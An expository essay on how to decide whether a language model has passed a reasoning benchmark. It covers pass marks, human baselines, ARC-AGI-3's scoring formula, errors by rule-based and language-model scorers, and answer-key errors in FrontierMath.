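# How to decide whether a language model has passed a reasoning test

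## What a reasoning test consists of and what a pass can mean

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce text of its own. A reasoning test is a set of problems that people give such a model to find out how well it can work things out. Researchers call a published test a benchmark and use it much as schools use a standardized exam. They give every model the same problems and rank the scores. The results can have large consequences. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links a long slump in AI funding to poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark, and the later boom to a 2012 benchmark for classifying images. Someone still has to decide whether a score counts as a pass and what ability a pass would show.

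### The parts of a test

In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model solves everyday word problems as well as adults do, and collects 100 such problems. In one, a baker makes 14 trays of 12 rolls and sells 95, and the model must work out how many are left. Each problem is an *item*. Every answer is a whole number (73 for the baker), and the *answer key* lists the 100 answers the evaluator considers correct. The *prompt* is the text the model receives, here the problem plus a note that the model may write out its steps before giving a final number. The *scorer* compares that number with the key. Here it is a short program, but in other tests it is a person or a second language model. The model gets one *attempt* at each item. The evaluator set the *pass mark* at 90 correct answers after looking at how a group of adults did on the same problems. If the model reaches 90,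 the evaluator plans to announce that the model solves such problems as well as the tested adults.

The remaining part of the test is the *harness*, the software that gives the model the problems and collects its answers. The model needs this software because it only turns text into text. The harness can also give the model a calculator, keep notes for it between steps, or call it repeatedly until it finishes a task. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, Van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) equates an agent, meaning a model that acts in steps and responds to the results, with the model plus its harness. Anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing the two together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. In the invented example, the harness does as little as possible. It sends each problem once, with no calculator and no record of earlier problems.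 A model that fails this way might pass with a calculator, and both results would be correct.

The vocabulary is not settled. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the terms tasks, trials and graders where others use items, attempts and scorers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a useful term, *protocol*, for all the operating decisions: which items to use, how to format prompts, how to query the model and how to score. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to record the protocol along with the model's version and the company hosting it, since the same model can perform materially worse on one host than on another.

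### What counts as reasoning

For testing purposes, reasoning can be defined simply as drawing conclusions from information one already has. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) uses nearly those words, and the baker problem fits this definition. Other researchers require more, and what they require affects which models would pass.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search through intermediate ideas, in which each step depends on the one before and the reasoner has to recognise when to stop. They separate this from memorization, which is near word-for-word recall, and from what they call comprehension, which is association between words and facts. In one of their examples, from a commonsense test, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include "populated areas". A model can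 pick that answer from the link between "people" and "populated", without any search. On this definition, nobody can tell from an item alone whether it tests reasoning, because the same item can require search from one model and only association from another. A model that has seen three school word problems may have to search for the answer to the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may complete a familiar pattern. They offer this last example as an intuition and did not measure it.

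Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, goes further and argues that language models do not reason at all. In Højer's survey, the usual definitions of reasoning require logical, systematic thinking. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text given the text so far, and its training rewards it for matching patterns in its data but does not enforce logic. Højer therefore attributes reasoning-like output to statistical regularities, and cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models were logically inconsistent. On this view, "inference", in the statistical sense of prediction from data, would be a better word than "reasoning".

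The description of the mechanism is fair, but I doubt it settles the matter, because we still have to measure how closely those regularities follow logic on a given range of problems. Højer proposes rewriting a problem without changing its logic and seeing how far the model's probabilities shift, but holds that a steady result would show only that the model is stable. The disagreement depends on whether reasoning is a kind of process or a kind of success. Right answers on enough well-chosen problems can establish only the second. An evaluator who scores only final answers, as in the invented example, has in practice treated reasoning as a kind of success.

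### Four claims that one score may support

Suppose the model in the invented example gets 93 items right. The evaluator could then say any of four things, from weak to strong:

1. The model gave right answers to these items under these conditions.
2. It does so reliably.
3. It has a general ability, of which these items are a sample.
4. It reasons as people do.

The claim about how the model scored on these items under these conditions needs little more than a correct answer key and a full record of the run. It would be true even if the model had memorized every answer.

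Measuring reliability takes repeated attempts, because a model's output varies from run to run. In Anthropic's example, a model with a 75% chance of success on each attempt gets three in a row right only about 42% of the time (0.75³). An average score doesn't show how consistent a model is from one attempt to the next. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes two sets of items on which a group of models scored about the same, roughly 83%. One set had word problems about small tables of data, and the other had logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. Results on the same question varied more between attempts for the arguments than for the table problems, where more of the variation was between questions.

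Inferring general ability from the score takes two separate steps. The smaller step is from these 100 problems to all the problems like them. NIST calls performance on the fixed set *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population *generalized accuracy*, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second. If the 100 items are a random draw from that population, the standard error of the score is the standard deviation of the item marks divided by the square root of the number of items. For 93 right out of 100, the standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07) / √100, or about 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 88 to 98. The model has therefore passed on these items, but the evaluator cannot rule out that it would score below 90% on the population they came from.

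The larger step is generalizing from "problems like these" to "mathematical reasoning" or simply "reasoning", and formulas for sampling error don't cover it. NIST has listed as an open research problem that some AI test results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting".

To say that a model reasons as people do, one needs evidence about how it gets its answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, explain why this is a separate question from whether the model has an ability. A model that had learned a general method of addition unlike the human one could still add, whereas a model that had only memorized a giant table of sums could not, because the table would be no help with a new sum. Ability depends on how general the method is, whether or not it resembles ours. Real models may fall somewhere in between. Van Duijn and colleagues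 report a 2025 finding by Nikankin and colleagues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each handle a narrow numerical pattern. This is neither a general algorithm nor a lookup table, and whether it counts as an ability to add presumably depends on how many sums the rules cover.

The announcement planned in the invented example is a claim of general ability over a narrow range. It covers "such problems" and not only the 100 items, but it doesn't cover whether the model works the way the adults do.

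### Whether a test measures what its name says

Psychologists call this question *construct validity*. A construct is something a test's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as reasoning. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are good evidence about the construct. The idea came from psychological testing, where researchers cannot check a personality score by observing personality directly.

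*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of the validity of language model benchmarks. It narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark, which 29 experts then reviewed. Reasoning was among the most common subjects, at 18.5%. The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five used a widely agreed definition. Benchmark makers took all their items from readily available data in 12.3% of cases, and some of their items in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

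These percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the survey leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Even so, 16% is low enough that only very large errors could make the true figure acceptable.

Bean and colleagues also divide a benchmark into four parts, which helps with any test: the *phenomenon* (what the makers want to measure), the *task* (what the model has to do), the *metric* (how the answers become a score) and the *claim* (what people conclude). They apply this to GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems similar to the invented ones. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is giving short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the key. GSM8K's makers attribute the difficulty to both reading comprehension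 and logical reasoning, and the problems also require arithmetic, so a wrong answer may come from any of the three. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but that problems arise when people extend the claim from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

The invented test has the same weak points. If its author picked numbers that are easy to multiply, a pass would be poor evidence about problems with harder numbers. Its answers are whole numbers largely because a program can mark them, so the test leaves out every problem whose proper answer is an explanation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of this tendency to measure whatever a machine can score.

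One can also use data to check whether a test measures the ability it is named for. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities and the benchmarks distinguish them, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often they did not. Across the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Accuracy scores on a well-known test of social bias also tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely than they tracked the other bias benchmarks. In one item from that test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has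 to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

This result weakens the case for treating a reasoning score as separate information from a knowledge score, but it does not prove that reasoning tests measure knowledge. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises a strong model's scores on everything, and two abilities can be correlated without being the same (children who are good at sums tend to have large vocabularies). *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem, that a single accuracy figure mixes language understanding, memory, shortcuts and reasoning. It proposes a profile of scores across different wordings of the same logical problem.

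### Competence, performance and two kinds of wrong verdict

Even a well-named test shows only what a model did on one occasion. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone shows of that ability at a particular time under particular conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of native English speakers who occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" even though they know how to conjugate the verb. The same speakers understand how nested clauses work, but they lose track of sentences with several of them because those sentences exceed their working memory.

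A model can pass a test without having the ability being tested (a *false pass*) or fail despite having it (a *false fail*). Millière and Rathkopf give the classroom examples of a student who cheats and a well-prepared student who panics. They define competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions, to avoid suggesting that a model "knows" things as a student does.

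A 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, described by van Duijn and colleagues, gives an example of a false pass. Models trained on records of taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn on a route almost perfectly, so a test of next turns would have passed them as knowing the city. When the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, the models' performance collapsed. The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the models' predictions, and it was full of impossible streets.

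A false fail can occur when a test requires more than the ability it is meant to measure. In a study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, Hu and Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar by asking which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave to each sentence, without asking the question. The second method often gave better results, because some models could handle the grammar but not the extra demand of answering a question about it. Sometimes the test itself is entirely at fault. Auditors of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, found that an item could require a script without specifying where to save it, even though the scorer checked one particular location. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails an item on every one of many attempts, the most likely explanation is a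 broken item.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction: they explain away successes and take failures at face value. They have a point, but someone who can blame every failure on conditions will never have to admit that a model lacks an ability. Firestone's two cases from psychology suggest how to avoid this. In each, researchers identified a possible obstacle, removed it and tested again. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, but this might only reflect clumsy hands. So psychologists gave them a test that didn't require hands. They showed the babies objects that floated without support, and the babies stared longer at those, as if surprised, which supported the explanation. A chimpanzee raised among people does not learn to speak, but this might only reflect the wrong vocal tract. So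 researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so his vocal tract could not have been the only obstacle.

The same procedure works for the invented test. Say the model scores 86, and its written steps show that on eight of the problems it set up the right calculation but multiplied wrongly. The evaluator can add a calculator to the harness and run the test again. If the score rises to 94, arithmetic was the obstacle. Whether the 86 was a false fail depends on the claim. If the claim is about reasoning, it arguably was, because the model set up each of those calculations correctly. But the evaluator wanted to claim that the model solves such problems as well as the tested adults, and for that claim the 86 was a fair fail unless the adults had calculators too.

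## Choosing the pass mark and the human comparison

A model that scores 86 on the invented test fails because the evaluator set the pass mark at 90, but it would pass if the mark were 85. The right mark can't be calculated, because it depends on what the evaluator wants to be able to claim. There are several established ways to choose a mark, and they lead to very different numbers.

### Guessers, round numbers and barely competent people

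The lowest pass mark in common use is the score expected from random guessing. On 100 multiple-choice items with four options each, a guesser averages 25 and reaches 33 less than one time in twenty. A model that scores 33 has therefore probably done something other than guess. This is useful to know about a very weak model, but it is little evidence that the model is any good. The mark would be almost useless on the invented test, where the answers are whole numbers and a random guess is nearly always wrong.

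Many pass marks are simply round numbers. The best-known example comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In 2025 ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the tests, offered $700,000 to teams that reached 85% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of about $2.50 per puzzle. ARC Prize gave no reason in its rules for choosing 85%. No team reached the mark that year, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams did in 2026, with a best score of 91.25%. A round number lets everyone know in advance what counts as success, which is most of what a competition needs, but it doesn't identify any ability that a team at 86% has and a team at 84% lacks.

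Examiners who license doctors or certify teachers need a pass mark they can defend, and many use the Angoff method, which the American psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. Judges who know the subject imagine someone just good enough to pass and estimate the probability that this person would answer each item correctly. The examiners average the judges' estimates for each item, then add up the averages to get the pass mark. If the average estimates for three items are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the pass mark is 2.4 out of 3, the number that such a person would get right on average.

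Nobody can score 2.4, so the examiners have to round, which matters a great deal on a short test. If success on one item doesn't affect success on the others, the imagined person gets all three right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.504. A mark of 3 would therefore fail about half of the people the judges consider good enough, while a mark of 2 would pass about 90% of them. With 100 items the rounding hardly matters. Even then, a person at the borderline falls below the mark about half the time, because the mark is that person's average score. Examiners who want fewer false fails have to lower the mark and accept more false passes.

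Unlike the 85%, an Angoff mark has a meaning, but it depends on how accurately the judges guess, and experts often misjudge how hard an item is for someone less skilled. Judges can picture a barely competent nurse because they have met some, but a language model may fail items that almost anyone would get right and solve others that most people get wrong. The mark can still be used to compare the model's total with the imagined person's, but a model that reaches it may lack the other abilities that make that person competent.

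An employer can ask whether the work is good enough to use, without referring to the imaginary person. Suppose a research firm gives a model tasks from the firm's own work, and senior staff grade the results by hand against what they expect of an employee. The firm could also set a lower bar, such as what it would accept from a contractor, so work that fails the employee standard might still pass. This kind of standard is easy to interpret because the firm knows what it would do with work that met it. But it is one organisation's standard for its own kind of work, and it covers more than reasoning. A report in which every inference is sound could still fail because the main finding doesn't appear until page nine.

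### Which humans, and which statistic

People who say that a model has reached "human level" usually mean that it has matched the score of some group of people. The same test can yield several human scores, so a human score may be no firmer a pass mark than a round number, even though it sounds firmer.

LeGris (2024) tested crowd-workers, people who do small paid tasks online, on the first version of ARC-AGI (ARC-AGI-1). They averaged 76.2% on the puzzles published for training and 64.2% on those published for evaluation. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on a third, private set, and together they solved every puzzle. The sets differ in difficulty, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but someone looking for a human score on ARC-AGI-1 could honestly report 64%,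 76%, 98% or nearly 100%.

The figures for ARC-AGI-2 spread even more widely. At least two people solved each puzzle, so the human score can be put at 100%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the average person's score as 60%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates an average of at most 53% from the test's technical report, in which about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle in the main evaluation set solved it. A model that scored 70% would therefore comfortably beat the average tester but still be far from the score needed to win the $700,000.

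The 100% means that at least one person in the group could solve each puzzle, and a figure like this can only rise as more people take part. The 53% is the average person's score. A model takes the test alone, so the average is the natural comparison for a claim about ordinary people. The group figure is useful for showing that the puzzles aren't broken or impossible.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

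The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, builds a human comparison into the score. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells, each with at least six levels. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines intelligence as efficiency in learning something new, and measures it by the number of actions a player needs when playing a game for the first time. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without adding to its count.

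For each level, the scorer divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets (1/2)², or 25%, for that level. A level it doesn't finish scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, because the early levels are deliberately easy and a player can sometimes finish them by luck. The total is the unweighted average of the game scores.

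Suppose a game has five levels, as in the paper's own illustrations. A model matches the human baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth:

| Level | Baseline actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
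| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 7 |

The game score is 7/15, or about 47%, but it depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Counting finished levels would give the same play 80%. Using the level weights without the squaring would give it 8/15, or about 53%.

The rule also has two caps. The first limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels the model finished, so in this game the model could not have scored above 10/15 however well it played the first four levels. The second limits the credit for beating the baseline. Without it, a model that found a 2-action shortcut on a level with a baseline of 20 would score (20/2)², or 100 times full marks, and that level would dominate its overall score.

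The size of this second cap is unclear. The formula in the April 2026 version of the paper limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of up to 1.32. The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also says that a level can earn at most 1.15. The difference affects only models that beat the baseline, which are the ones near the pass mark. In the example, a model that earns the maximum on the first four levels can still score 100% for the game if it uses about 20% more actions than the baseline on level 5 with a maximum of 1.15, or about 68% more with a maximum of 1.32. Under either maximum, a model can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a perfect score as matching it on all of them.

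### The people behind the baseline

The foundation gathered its human data in person at a testing centre in San Francisco. According to its paper, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A tester got through about nine games in each 90-minute session. Testers received $115 to $140 for taking part, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and were asked to stop after 20 minutes, with a hard limit of 30. They got the same short instructions as the models, and nobody told them that the games were a test for AI.

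About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this check. The statement is true by construction, since the makers revised or dropped any game that failed. The check is fairly lenient. If only one person in five could solve a game, a panel of ten would still include two or more solvers about 62% of the time.

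The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the middle two counts if an even number of people completed it. It was originally the second-best player's count. ARC Prize changed this after finding at least one level where an unlucky early choice made the lowest action count impossible to reach, so a single lucky run could set the standard. At the same time, it raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%, because one weak level still denied a perfect score to players who were well ahead of the baseline on most levels. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

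Taking the median of the finishers makes a large difference on late levels, where few people are left. Of the 14 people who tried the public game bp35, two reached the end. The baseline for its last level is therefore the slower of those two, whereas the median of all 14 testers would be someone who never reached the end.

### Whether the average person passes

The paper counts ARC-AGI-3 as beaten when a model matches or exceeds human-level action efficiency on games it has never seen, averaged over all the private games. "Human-level" here means the baseline, which is much better than the average tester's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

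OpenAI had a reason to welcome a low human figure, because it was explaining its own poor result, but the published data make the estimate believable. Across the public games, testers finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In the game ft09, four of the ten testers completed all six levels, and the others completed three, two, two, one, none and none. Even if all ten had matched the baseline on every level they completed, the cap on unfinished games would have limited their average score to 46%. A LessWrong user, momom2, had earlier estimated a human average of 40% to 80% from the paper's graphs.

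The average on the private games, which are the ones that count, is harder to estimate. The April paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private games, the part of the private set on which it tests commercial models. The typical tester's score on the private games could therefore be above or below 48%.

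The headline comparison at launch was that humans could solve 100% of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. According to momom2, this was "basically p-hacking", meaning that the makers had picked the measure that gave the result they wanted. The complaint is partly right, because the 100% counts games that at least two people solved, whereas the figure of below 1% measures how efficiently a single model played. On the same scale, the comparison would have been something like 48% against less than 1%. That gap is still large enough to show that people were far better at these games in March 2026, but the headline human figure was about twice what an ordinary person achieved.

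There is still a reasonable case for a bar above the human average. Some testers failed games they might have been able to solve. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, though testers could take 20, and only $5 depended on each game. The foundation excluded some sessions in which people rushed with little effort, but it can't have caught everyone who lost interest, so the human average probably includes false fails. People who finished a level showed that they could do it, and the median person among them fairly represents someone who has understood the game. The higher bar also suits the foundation's aim of detecting artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. For that purpose, a false pass would be more embarrassing than a false fail.

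Even so, the bar shouldn't be called "human level" without saying which humans. A model at 60% would be ahead of the average tester, but a newspaper reader would take the score to mean that the model can do 60% of what an ordinary person can. The argument matters somewhat less in practice now that models have cleared the high bar too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found in September 2026 that the model, with its developer's memory features switched on, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

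### Whether to square

The paper defends squaring as a way to separate players who are nearly as efficient as people from players who waste moves. Without it, a model that took twice as many actions as a person would earn half marks, and a model that tried moves at random until something worked could earn a fair amount of credit. Squaring gives the first model a quarter of the marks and the second almost nothing.

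The main objection, which momom2 also raises, is that the score then barely distinguishes between models well below the baseline. Official runs stop a model once it has used five times the human median on a level, so the lowest score for a completed level is (1/5)², or 4%. A model that worked out the rules and goals of all 135 unfamiliar games and finished every level at that pace would score 4% in total, while a model that finished nothing would score 0%. Most people would consider the difference between them far larger than four points.

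Squaring also magnifies errors in the baseline. If a level's baseline is 10% too high by chance, a model below the cap gets a score 21% too high on that level, because 1.1² is 1.21. With two to ten people finishing each level, errors of this size must be common, though they should partly cancel out over many games.

These objections apply mostly to scores in the middle of the range. With or without squaring, a model gets full marks on a level only if it matches the baseline, so squaring has little effect on whether a model passes at 100%. It mainly changes how low a failing score is. Reading the number of completed levels alongside the score gives a better picture of progress from one model to the next.

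### Where the mark of 90 comes from

In the invented example, the planned announcement compares the model with the tested adults, so the pass mark has to come from their scores. Forty adults attempted the 100 problems with pen and paper and no calculator. They averaged 90 right answers, and the evaluator made that the pass mark.

The evaluator could have set other pass marks using the same forty people. Ten of them struggled and averaged 78, while the other thirty averaged 94. The ten low scorers pulled the overall average down to 90, below the median of 93, so a model that gets 91 right scores above the average but below more than half of the adults. If the evaluator had left out those ten, much as ARC-AGI-3 leaves out players who don't finish a level, the pass mark would have been 94, and a model with 93 right answers would have failed. If at least two adults solved each problem, the evaluator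 could also have reported that humans score 100%.

The average suits the planned announcement, provided that the announcement says "as well as the tested adults did on average". But the average has a margin of error. The forty scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, so the standard error of their average is 8/√40, or about 1.3 points, and another forty adults from the same population could easily have put the mark at 88 or 92. A model that scores 93 would pass in either case, but the result for a model that scores 89 could depend on which adults were tested.

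## Marking the final answer

A pass mark of 90 is only useful if the scorer marks answers correctly. On the first run of the invented test, the scorer gives the model 84, a clear fail. The evaluator reads the 16 answers that lost marks, and several look right. The scorer has to find the answer in the model's text, put it in a standard form and compare it with the key, and it can go wrong at each step.

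### From the model's text to a mark

Models rarely reply with just a number. For the baker problem, a model might work through the multiplication and subtraction and end with "So 73 of the 168 rolls are left." A scorer that takes the last number in the text records 168 and marks the answer wrong. One that looks for 73 anywhere in the text marks it right, but would also accept a reply that reached 73 and then changed its answer to 75. Most test makers therefore ask for the answer in a fixed place, such as after the words "Final answer", and a model that puts it elsewhere loses the mark. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scorer errors, reports that the method of finding the answer can by itself shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

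Next, the scorer removes differences that don't matter, such as spaces, a full stop at the end or the comma in 1,250. The simplest way to compare the result with the key is an *exact match*, which accepts only identical characters. An exact match rejects 0.5 if the key has 1/2, so many scorers add an *equivalence check*, in which a program works out whether the two expressions have the same value. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical sequence: take the answer that follows the reasoning, convert it to a standard form, accept it if it matches the key exactly, and otherwise run the equivalence check. Skywork's developers found that converting the key directly could change the expression, so they first wrapped it in the notation that models use for a final answer.

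Small choices in scoring software have large effects. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) compares four scorer set-ups, using 4,990 different answers from maths problem sets plus synthetic ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Two settings of one software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. The rewrites were a stress test, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary model answers.

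One of the four set-ups also accepted wrong answers, because its scorer allowed any number within one part in 10,000 of the key. That is sensible for rounded decimals, but when the key is a whole number of 10,000 or more, the whole numbers on either side of it also count as right. If the key is 10,000, for example, the scorer accepts 9,999 and 10,001. A test like the invented one, where every answer is a whole number, should have no allowance.

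Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors occur with real model answers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They ran three popular rule-based scorers on answers to problems from four maths collections. To determine which answers were right, they used the language model GPT-4o, after checking that its judgments closely matched people's on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the scorers accepted were right, but the scorers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder collections. On general science problems, they accepted less than 60% of the right answers. Typical rules don't match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for instance.

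A model that solved 90 problems out of 100 would score about 77 with a scorer that accepts 86% of right answers and no wrong ones. Stronger models tend to lose more marks this way, because they solve problems whose answers are complicated enough to write in many ways.

*TinyV* (2025) lists differences in language, formatting and notation as the most common reasons that scorers reject right answers. Language is the largest of these, especially where the answer key or the model's answer contains ordinary words. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were right. That figure is a share of the rejected answers, not of all right answers.

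### Language models as judges

No fixed set of rules can decide every case, because, as *AutoVerifier* (2026) points out, whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question and the scoring criterion. An answer of 3.14 is fine if the question asks for π to two decimal places and wrong if it asks for the exact value. Many evaluators therefore give the question, the key and the model's answer to a second language model and ask it whether the answer is right. (Marking a proof is harder, because there may be no single answer to match.)

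The error rates of these judges vary a great deal:

| Scorer and material | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based scorer, 500 MATH problems (Gupta and Joshi) | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model judge, same problems (Gupta and Joshi) | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Language model judge, legal questions (*Beyond Case Law*) | 15% | 3% |

Gupta and Joshi conclude that rule-based scorers mostly err by rejecting right answers and model judges mostly by accepting wrong ones, though they note exceptions. The legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) is an exception. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. In nearly all the disagreements, it rejected a right answer, often because the answer, though true, was not specific enough. The human raters accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge only 62.1%, so using the judge lowered the tested model's score by almost ten points.

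An agreement figure alone doesn't show a loss like that. *AMA-Bench* (2026) reports that its judge matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. If the errors in the other 7.33% were split evenly between rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones, the total score would be about right, but if they were all of one kind, it would be off by more than seven points, enough to change many verdicts.

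If a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, one can calculate their effect on the score. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers it accepts and *r* the share of right answers it rejects. The expected score is then

reported score = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*) × true score.

For the judge in the second row of the table, *a* is 0.336 and *r* is 0.162, so a model that really solves 90% of the problems would score about 79%, and a model that solves 40% would score about 54%. The judge would cut a real gap of 50 points to 25 and make the weak model look much better than it is.

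Some judges will accept an answer with nothing in it. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which researchers submitted only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase such as "Thought process:". Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Newer judges can do much better on simple cases. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a test of the researchers' judge on constructed answers, including blanks, changes of notation and whole numbers off by one. The judge correctly marked 113 of the 114 cases based on MATH. Its one error on those cases and its two errors on problems from AIME, an American maths competition, all involved blank answers. The researchers' software already marked blanks wrong without consulting the judge. Any evaluator can check a judge on constructed answers before testing a model.

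Huang and colleagues applied the rules first and sent only the rejected answers to a model judge. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. Checking only the rejected answers is reasonable because the rules so rarely accept a wrong one. Adding more judges may help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

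### When the key is wrong

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred problems written by expert mathematicians. Nearly all are unpublished, and a typical one takes a researcher hours to solve. The research group Epoch AI, which made the test, avoids most of the difficulty of finding the final answer in a model's response by having the model submit a short Python function. A program then checks the value that the function returns, though even a perfect scorer gives wrong marks if the answer key is wrong.

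Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* says that Epoch estimated an error rate of 7% when it first released the test, counting fatally ambiguous questions as well as faults in the answer key or the checking program. The estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%, or 147 of the original 350. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest.

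In Tier 4 alone, 19 of 50 problems had errors. If each error led to a correct answer being marked wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored 62% and failed a test with a pass mark of 70%.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to about 72.5% on Tier 4. The corrections can explain nearly all of this rise only if they helped the model almost every time. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 faulty problems and then solved all 12 corrected ones, with its other results unchanged, its score would have risen to about 70%. Chance differences between runs could account for the remaining two or three points.

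The ranking of models changed much less. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's posts, describes higher scores and broadly similar rankings. We would expect this if most of the errors made every model that solved the problem lose marks, though Nwadike and colleagues cite corrections to other benchmarks that did change rankings. Even when a test ranks models reasonably well, it can be useless for deciding whether any of them reaches 70%.

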